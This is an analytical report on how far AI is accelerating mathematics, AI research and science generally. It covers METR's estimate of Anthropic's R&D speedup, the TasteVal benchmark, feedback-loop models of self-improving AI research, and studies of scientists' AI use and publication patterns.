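Lean verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in less than a day, so people now know that the hypothesis is true, but they cannot follow why. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to write a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long but unfinished. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and did not prove any of them outright.

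The same gap exists for less famous results. If a specialist needs two weeks to fully understand one of OpenAI's papers, understanding all 372 would take one person about 15 years of work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of these results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways.

Whether this slows research depends on who takes the next step, people or AI. An agent can cite a theorem in a Lean library without anyone understanding its proof, so AI can build one result on another without waiting for people. Aaronson acknowledges this possibility for anyone happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. But people have to understand what has been proved if they are to choose the problems, teach the subject or notice that a theorem matters for physics, and AI doesn't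 yet seem to speed up understanding nearly as much as proving.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its submission rules because of AI. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Even with the cap, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the usual number. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv have also surged.

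The video requirement makes sense only if correctness is no longer enough. A valid proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, because it was hard to produce one without that understanding. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty to apply the same reasoning to hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them.

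## AI research itself

Like mathematics, AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and a program can often score the result. But AI researchers who improve a model can use it to build its successor, whereas proving a theorem doesn't give mathematicians a better tool for proving the next one.

A common problem in AI research is choosing the text on which to train a language model. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 5 billion. The pool consists of raw web pages in nine languages, including spam and cookie notices. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection and measures how well the model predicts clean text it hasn't seen. The researcher then changes the selection and tries again. This iterative development doesn't require preparing physical materials or recruiting patients.

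Some AI research is less convenient, because experiments need expensive chips and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that problems at the leading companies rarely come with such a clear score, so researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but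 had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models and dated each from the day most employees could use it.

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
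| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the full uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

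METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A fairly slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the acceleration look larger. But the newest unreleased models continue the faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

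METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, but thinks that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's estimates imply a speedup of about 1.7 from AI. (Two to the power of 0.8 is 1.74, which leaves a factor of 1.15 for everything else.) The 1.7 comes closer than the overall factor of 2 to measuring research acceleration, which shouldn't include the effect of hiring more people.

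Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions weaken the 80% figure more than the estimate of 2. Readers can't see METR's reasons for the 80%, whereas the 2 is close to the 1.9 from the published analysis. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration can continue.

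The company had been more cautious in public. In an August report, it estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate there was just below 2, but it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

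### From benchmark scores to research

Scores can rise faster even if researchers work no faster. Epoch AI, which developed the index, found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. AI was doing little AI research then, so a new way of training models may be enough to nearly double the rate of growth. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of this faster growth. But another new training method could have had a similar effect in late 2025.

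The index also measures only tasks with clear answers. Companies can train models on large numbers of such tasks, so models may improve faster on them than on open-ended work.

However, researchers may have sped up by much more than a factor of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

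1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software improvements, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three to double the total from two units to four. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that software is improving two to three times as fast as before.
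2. Software improvements require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. To go two to three times as fast with the same computing power, a company needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore puts the current gain in labour at about tenfold.

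A tenfold gain here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, because a larger team loses time to coordination.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that the two figures are surprisingly close. But METR considers the polls very loose evidence, and its first trial with programmers showed that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

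Cotra's figure is also sensitive to the square root in the second step. If the exponent on labour were 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving software three times as fast would take 4.8 times as much labour, and if it were 0.3, 39 times as much. The agreement between 10 and 12 may therefore be partly luck.

One researcher told METR that writing the code for a single idea used to take up to two days, so some experiments never seemed worth the trouble. The researcher said that people now try far more ideas with AI.

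### TasteVal

When experiments are easy to write, the main expense is running them, so it matters more which ones a researcher chooses. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal tests the ability to choose experiments, which is one part of research taste.

The benchmark has eight new AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the results, but can't write code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment and runs it on a single chip, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, who worked through the same coding agent with the same budget. Models are compared with the best expert attempt on each problem.

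Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the chip time needed to reach the same score. If an expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. An attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Until December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every three months. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models now match the experts much sooner, but the lead they build up in the remaining time is growing slowly. A company that wants the best possible result therefore gains less than one would expect from the 2.3 figure.

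Fixing the coding agent lets the test compare judgment separately from programming skill, but the test doesn't measure how much a newer model would gain from writing better code or noticing something odd while debugging. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 both plan the experiments and write the code, its efficiency hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.84), so splitting the two jobs probably doesn't distort the results much. But they tried this only with Opus 4.8, which was already the fixed coding agent. The test also doesn't show how experts would do if they wrote their own code or used AI to plan experiments, which they weren't allowed to do.

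Four other results help to show how far TasteVal applies to real AI research:

- On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had seen the score. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant.
- The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck.
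- None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't show that people were more original.
- The problems were given, so nobody had to decide what was worth studying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to that by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%.

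Models already choose experiments well when the goal is clear and results can be scored reliably. There is much less evidence that they can decide which goals a research group should pursue.

### Too many agents to supervise

People still make many of those decisions, and they are running short of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study.

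*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with AI agents was spent waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, an agent that worked instantly would shorten such a session by only about 20%. The share of sessions in which employees dealt with managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

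The 80% doesn't mean that the company loses 80% of its potential output, because an idle agent costs little and its user is probably attending to another one. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. How much of a person's time each result takes matters more. Suppose a researcher can give agents six hours of attention a day and each experiment needs half an hour of it. The researcher can then supervise 12 experiments a day, however many agents are available. Halving the attention each experiment needs would double that number.

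Output per person has still risen a lot. Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as in December 2025, and PyTorchKR reports that the company deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. The study didn't assign agents at random, and code changes aren't research results. The fivefold growth in code is compatible with METR's estimate that the models are improving about twice as fast as before if much of the new code went into failed experiments or tools that few people needed.

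The attention bottleneck, like Liang's argument that people have to supply the novel decisions, applies only as long as agents need supervision. Staff told METR about early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

### The feedback loop

If AI eventually does all the research, human attention no longer limits the pace of research. Better models then do more research, which produces better models. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

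Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a fixed number of chips. Let E be all the research effort so far. Suppose each doubling of E yields r doublings of A. If both start at 1, then

A = E^r

When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A also doubles the research done per month:

dE/dt = kA = kE^r

Here k is a constant that sets the initial speed. The growth rate of software efficiency is then

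(dA/dt)/A = rkE^(r − 1)

Since E always grows, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

The same result follows without calculus. After each doubling of A, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort. If r is 0.5, that is four times the effort at twice the speed, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only about 1.4 times the effort, so it arrives sooner. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

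| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 90 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | 15 months |

With r at 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 21 months. This is impossible, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop the process first. With r at 0.5, software takes seven and a half years to improve sixteenfold.

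The available estimates of r are indirect and fall on both sides of 1. Jaffe and Sherburn describe one by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who calculated that each additional point on the Epoch index must raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. They estimated the actual effect at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps researchers. The ratio of the actual effect to the required one, about 0.6, plays the same role as r, so on this estimate the loop would fade.

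That calculation counts the additional work AI does but not its growing skill at choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added the trend from TasteVal, the loop sustained itself across most of Cunningham and colleagues' plausible range for the benefit of better researchers. This result assumes that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

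Jaffe and Sherburn also put TasteVal's trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, improvements in taste alone made each doubling faster than the last in 51% of simulations. TasteVal's trend raised this to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, which assume that the trend since December continues and that the unmeasured parts of taste improve just as quickly.

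### Computing power for experiments

In the equation for the loop, doubling AI labour doubles research effort. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. Under that assumption, doubling labour on a fixed number of chips multiplies effort by only 1.4. This halves the effective value of r, so a value of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and the loop slows down instead of speeding up.

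The limit is even tighter if labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the figure Benjamin Jones uses for the median field of science, and labour and experiments start out equally important. Then even unlimited labour can at most double research effort, and the loop stalls whatever the value of r.

More efficient training software can ease this limit by letting the same chips run more experiments. Better taste can also ease it, which is why TasteVal matters for the feedback loop. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubled what a company could learn from the same chips, effort would double and r would return to its full value. Experiments near the full size of a new model would still be a problem, because each uses a large share of a company's chips.

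METR's estimate provides some evidence about which assumption is right. Cotra infers that software is improving two to three times as fast as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, additional labour could at most double the rate, so a larger speedup would mean either that AI labour substitutes for experiments more easily than that elasticity implies, or that Anthropic has been running many more experiments. Tadepalli (2026) favours the second explanation in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR's 80%, and the acceleration will depend on how many more chips Anthropic can get.

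### Cotra and Erdil

Cotra published the extrapolation on 6 November 2026, the day after METR's assessment, and calls it naive. In it, faster research produces models that speed up research still more, and this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues have also shortened their forecasts, and now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

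In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Cotra and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of the other things research needs. In Cotra's calculation, each increase in labour can speed up research by the same proportion as the last, even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Erdil has long argued that computing power and data would hold back an acceleration driven by software alone. On that view, a first tenfold increase in labour would help a great deal, and a second would help much less.

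Data matter most for the last part of Cotra's extrapolation, from automated AI research to superintelligence. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern only AI research. An AI system that is excellent at improving language models might still need data from hospitals, factories or courtrooms to match the best people who work there, and those data may take years to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

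The findings so far fit Cotra's assumption somewhat better, at least for the next year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But the findings come from one company over one year, and a bottleneck on experiments wouldn't show clearly until labour had become much more abundant.

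The next increase in labour should provide better evidence about which assumption is right. Suppose the gain from AI rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, while computing power for experiments grows at its usual rate. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, software would improve 3.2 times as fast as it does now. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it would improve only 9% faster.

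## What has been measured across science as a whole

METR's assessment covers one kind of research at one company. Biology, physics and economics have no common score like the Epoch index, so evidence about science as a whole comes from four kinds of study. Experiments that assign AI at random can establish its effects, but so far only on narrow outcomes. Publication records cover millions of scientists, but those who adopted AI may already have differed from those who did not. Usage logs record what scientists ask AI to do, but not what they would have achieved without it. Surveys collect scientists' own estimates of the time AI saves them, and the accuracy of these estimates depends on how well they judge their own work.

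### Feedback on 31,000 papers

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unsolicited AI feedback changes what scientists do with their papers. The study used preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from the first half of 2024, all from arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The analysis included 15,542 papers whose authors received feedback and 15,478 whose authors didn't, in 150 fields.

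For each paper in the first group, a language model wrote a review, suggested other titles and checked the grammar. The authors received an email with a private link to the results one to five months after posting the paper, while authors in the control group were not contacted.

Over the next month, authors posted 0.044 new versions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group, a statistically significant increase of 12.55%. This is one additional revision for every 200 papers, or just under 80 in the whole experiment.

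The effect of reading the feedback must be larger, because the average includes authors who never opened the email. But the control group received no email, so some authors may have revised their papers because a message reminded them of the work. Wang and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation. They found hardly any difference in corrections to language and formatting, and a tendency towards more changes of substance, though that tendency is only suggestive.

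When all the authors worked outside English-speaking countries, feedback increased revisions by 20%. The increase was similar for researchers early in their careers and for those with few citations. For the opposite groups, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. AI may well help most where authors have few colleagues to ask, but a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, because both estimates are imprecise.

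The experiment did not measure speed or quality. Revising a paper takes an author more time and may not improve the paper. The trial that gave social scientists coding agents came closer to measuring research acceleration, but it covered only one group of fields.

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had released it in November 2024, and for several months it seemed to be much stronger evidence of AI's effect on research. The paper reported that a large company gave 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Economists and journalists quoted these numbers widely, and Griffin and colleagues linked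 to the paper in their November 2024 essay.

A randomised design doesn't help if the data are unreliable. Readers couldn't check the company's records because the company was unnamed and the records were confidential, but anyone can look up the version histories that Wang and colleagues used.

### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Publication records are also public, and they cover far more of science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to detect from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. Against expert labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed AI papers and false alarms. It identified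 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't.

The factor of three doesn't measure how much AI accelerates research, because scientists with large groups, good computers and plenty of funding publish more anyway and can more easily try a new method. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published any AI papers, which may also put more of the productive scientists in the AI group, since someone who publishes a lot has more chances to qualify.

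To see how much this can matter, suppose AI has no effect on anyone's output, and every paper has a 0.75% chance of using it. Of 1,000 scientists, 900 write 10 papers each and 100 write 100 each.

| | Scientists who write 10 papers | Scientists who write 100 papers | Average papers per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one AI paper | 65 | 53 | 50 |
| No AI papers | 835 | 47 | 15 |

The scientists with an AI paper publish 3.4 times as much as the others, although AI did not increase their output. Real careers vary in other ways, so the true bias could be much smaller or larger.

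Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers, and AI users still did better. This makes it less likely that the whole gap comes from ability or resources they had at the start. But some scientists may have become more productive later for other reasons, and then had more chances to publish an AI paper. The team acknowledges that it can't fully establish cause and effect.

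The results also provide little evidence about today's assistants and agents, because most of the data come from the decades before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant training a model on scientific data. A chemist who has a language model write the analysis code but doesn't mention it in the abstract counts as a non-user.

### Does AI narrow the range of research?

Hao and colleagues also measured how widely AI papers spread across topics. They used a model to map each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers, and compared the diameters of the regions the batches covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields.

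Papers that cited the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that work used AI. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws scientists towards popular problems, which they work on without taking much notice of each other. Topics with a lot of data attracted the most AI research, while a topic's earlier citations and funding priority made almost no difference.

However, these figures compare AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers are a small share of the total, so they could cluster tightly without narrowing the range of science as a whole. That range shrinks only if AI draws people away from other topics. Two papers that use neural networks may also look alike because they describe similar methods, even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours.

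James Evans, a sociologist who worked on the study, thinks AI is drawing researchers away from some problems. In an interview with WKMS radio (2026), he described "a narrowing of science around what it is that these tools can do" and named rare diseases among the neglected problems. That example is plausible, since there is little data on diseases that affect few patients.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Older models tended to produce similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. No model suggested, without being asked, that an effect would be absent, which people do more readily. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued a high chance of being right over novelty. So some of the narrowing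 may come from what people choose to pursue, and better models alone wouldn't correct that.

Evans's study also compares 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. Claims that something has no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT came out, and the range of ideas narrowed. Many other things changed in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. If it was, the loss of negative findings could slow research, because other groups would waste time testing ideas that had already failed.

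### What scientists ask AI to do

Usage logs are better suited to measuring the use of today's language models, because they record help that abstracts don't mention. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other universities, analysed about 15 million interactions with Gemini. Only some of these came from scientists, so software removed leisure and schoolwork, kept interactions from people in occupations where research is common, and then separated their scientific work from their other tasks.

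Scientists accounted for a larger share of Gemini use than of the workforce. The team that measured this also catalogued more than 2,600 specialised AI models and found that scientists use these mainly to predict, classify or generate data, while they use language models mainly for coding, general analysis and manuscripts. Better language models may therefore increase the use of specialised ones, as when Claude ran existing protein-design models by itself.

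OpenAI's study covers fewer people but in more detail. For it, Liao and colleagues analysed 580,186 scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent between 20 August and 22 September 2026, an average of 319 each. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 26.9%.

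Only 0.4% of messages were requests for a whole piece of research to be done without supervision. Counting messages understates the importance of these requests, because one of them can start hours of work. If each saved a scientist ten hours and every other message saved ten minutes, the 0.4% would account for almost a fifth of the time saved.

OpenAI emphasises in its summary that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. However, a scientist needed to send only three messages about ideas to be counted, or about 1% of an average user's total, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese press account. Scientists asked ChatGPT to propose a research question in 23% of the messages about ideas, wanted help refining an idea they already had in 36%, and brought a specific problem to work on in 35%.

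Logs from one product cover only that product's users, who may not be typical of scientists in general. Reading and writing are the most common uses in OpenAI's data, whereas data analysis is the most common in Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions. The scientists in OpenAI's study had applied for free access to better models, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

To protect privacy, OpenAI's researchers had software classify the messages and didn't read them. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese press report, notes that nobody could therefore check the classifications by hand. Outsiders can't check the raw data either, which was also the problem with the materials paper. However, several companies have published such studies independently, and an error in one company's data is unlikely to appear in all of them.

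### Seven hours a week

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the US and the UK, nearly half of whom use AI every day. On average, the researchers reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. If they work 40 hours a week, they now do what would once have taken 47, a speedup of about 1.2 times.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that 88% of scientists spend more than a tenth of the time AI saves them verifying its output, and nearly half spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already allow for this, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking gains only a little over five, and the speedup falls to 1.13.

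The survey also suggests that faster desk work has increased the pressure on laboratories. About 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later steps such as experiments and validation, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering.

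A backlog of untested hypotheses matters little if most of them are weak. If many are strong, a laboratory would get more results from another technician than from a better language model. The survey didn't assess the hypotheses' quality, though Codreanu told Gamble that many of them seem worth considering. Codreanu hopes AI can also help laboratories decide which ideas to test first, by scoring them for feasibility, novelty and expected value. But laboratories would still have to decide how to weigh easy, modest experiments against risky, important ones.

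About half of the respondents said AI encouraged them towards safer projects, consistent with Hao and colleagues' finding about topics. But most also reported broader research agendas and more insights from other disciplines. Both can be true if AI makes unusual possibilities easier to see but saves the most time on familiar ones.

OpenAI's survey produced a much higher estimate of the speedup. Its 251 participants, drawn from the same programme as the usage data, estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, and that coding would take almost three times as long. These figures are averages over kinds of work, while Google's respondents estimated savings over a whole week, so the two results may be compatible. For example, someone who spends eight hours a week on work that would take 1.9 times as long without AI saves about seven hours.

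But neither survey measured how fast anyone worked. 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly. His doubt is worth taking seriously because programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. About 45% of OpenAI's respondents also said that having to check or correct AI's answers limited its value.

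OpenAI asked participants in its study to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% thought AI would bring it sooner, 72% expected to gain at least three years (a speedup of at least 1.4 times), and 21.6% expected to gain at least seven (at least 3.3 times). These are the expectations of people who had signed up for a programme to use AI, and they don't show whether AI has already brought any discovery forward.

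When asked what limits their research, 52% of respondents chose time or staff, 44% chose funding and 26% chose the difficulty of validating or reproducing results. AI can help with the shortage of time, but it may make validation harder by producing more results to check.

### More papers and slower progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could help individual scientists and still slow science as a whole. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they find that every available measure shows progress staying constant or slowing. For example, scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as highly as the earlier ones, though far more people were doing research by then.

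On their account, the growing number of papers may itself be part of the problem:

1. Universities can count papers more easily than they can judge progress, so they reward scientists for publishing a lot.
2. Scientists can read only a limited number of papers. As the total rises, they rely more on famous ones, and a new idea is more likely to go unnoticed.
3. Unusual work therefore becomes a bad bet for a career, and scientists choose safer projects.
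4. AI makes papers easier to produce, which strengthens each of these effects.

The second step can be illustrated with simple numbers. If a field publishes 5,000 papers a year and a researcher reads 250, an average paper has a 5% chance of reaching that researcher. If the field doubles its output, the chance falls to 2.5%. But AI may also help people read more. Reading was the most common use in OpenAI's data, and a researcher who covered 500 papers with AI's help would bring the chance back to 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the tools would direct everyone to the same papers, as they think Google Scholar already does.

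They also expect AI to add errors. Even before language models, mistakes in machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Scientists rarely test their software as thoroughly as companies do, and peer reviewers usually don't look at it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) found the same habits with AI-written code. Of 527 accounts from researchers who program, more than half described running the code to see whether it worked, but few mentioned automated tests or a review by another person. Researchers' confidence in their checking was unrelated to the methods they used.

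This part of the argument may soon be out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI to find errors, and models have since become very good at this in tests. But that only helps if someone runs the checks. Journals have little incentive to run them, though they could require a report from an error-finding model with every submission at little cost.

Better predictions can keep scientists using a wrong theory for longer. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding small extra circles to the orbits. The theory that the planets circle the Sun replaced theirs because it was simpler, not because its predictions were much better. Training an AI model only to predict planetary positions would not have favored the simpler theory.

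Submissions to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, have doubled, which is consistent with the claim that AI makes papers easier to produce. But STOC is only one conference, and its field is unusually well suited to AI.

More submissions mean more work for reviewers, some of whom are turning to AI. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this. If AI both writes and reviews more of the literature, publication will be weaker evidence that a competent person has examined a paper.

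The number of papers is a poor measure of progress, so a rise in it doesn't show that progress has slowed. Paper counts overstate progress when AI helps an author split one project into three papers or write up a result that wasn't worth publishing, and understate it when a major advance takes a different form. AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures are in a database, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of code with a four-page note. Citation measures have similar problems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the citation-based measure in one of their main sources doesn't classify AlphaFold as disruptive.

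Some of the additional papers may come from scientists who can now publish results they once struggled to write up in English. Their experiments take just as long as before and the research is no worse, but other people can learn from the results.

Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI raises output without raising progress, which they allow may not hold in every field. AI resolved 32 famous problems in six months. Mathematicians had stated these problems long before, so the count doesn't depend on how many papers anyone wrote. Medicine has a similar measure in approved treatments, but no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by November 2026. Averaging the two fields would hide this difference.

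## How much further the acceleration could go

AI has sped up mathematics far more than medicine, so forecasts for science as a whole depend on whether the slower fields can catch up. Some forecasters expect a century of progress in about a decade, while others expect research to change the world only gradually, however capable AI becomes.

### Four forecasts

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for weeks and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can direct robots and people in a laboratory.

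Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks more talent could make these discoveries ten times as frequent, because the same few people often make them and many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Part of that time went on experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria, which weakens the example. A list of discoveries that came late also leaves out the ideas that talented people pursued for years without success.

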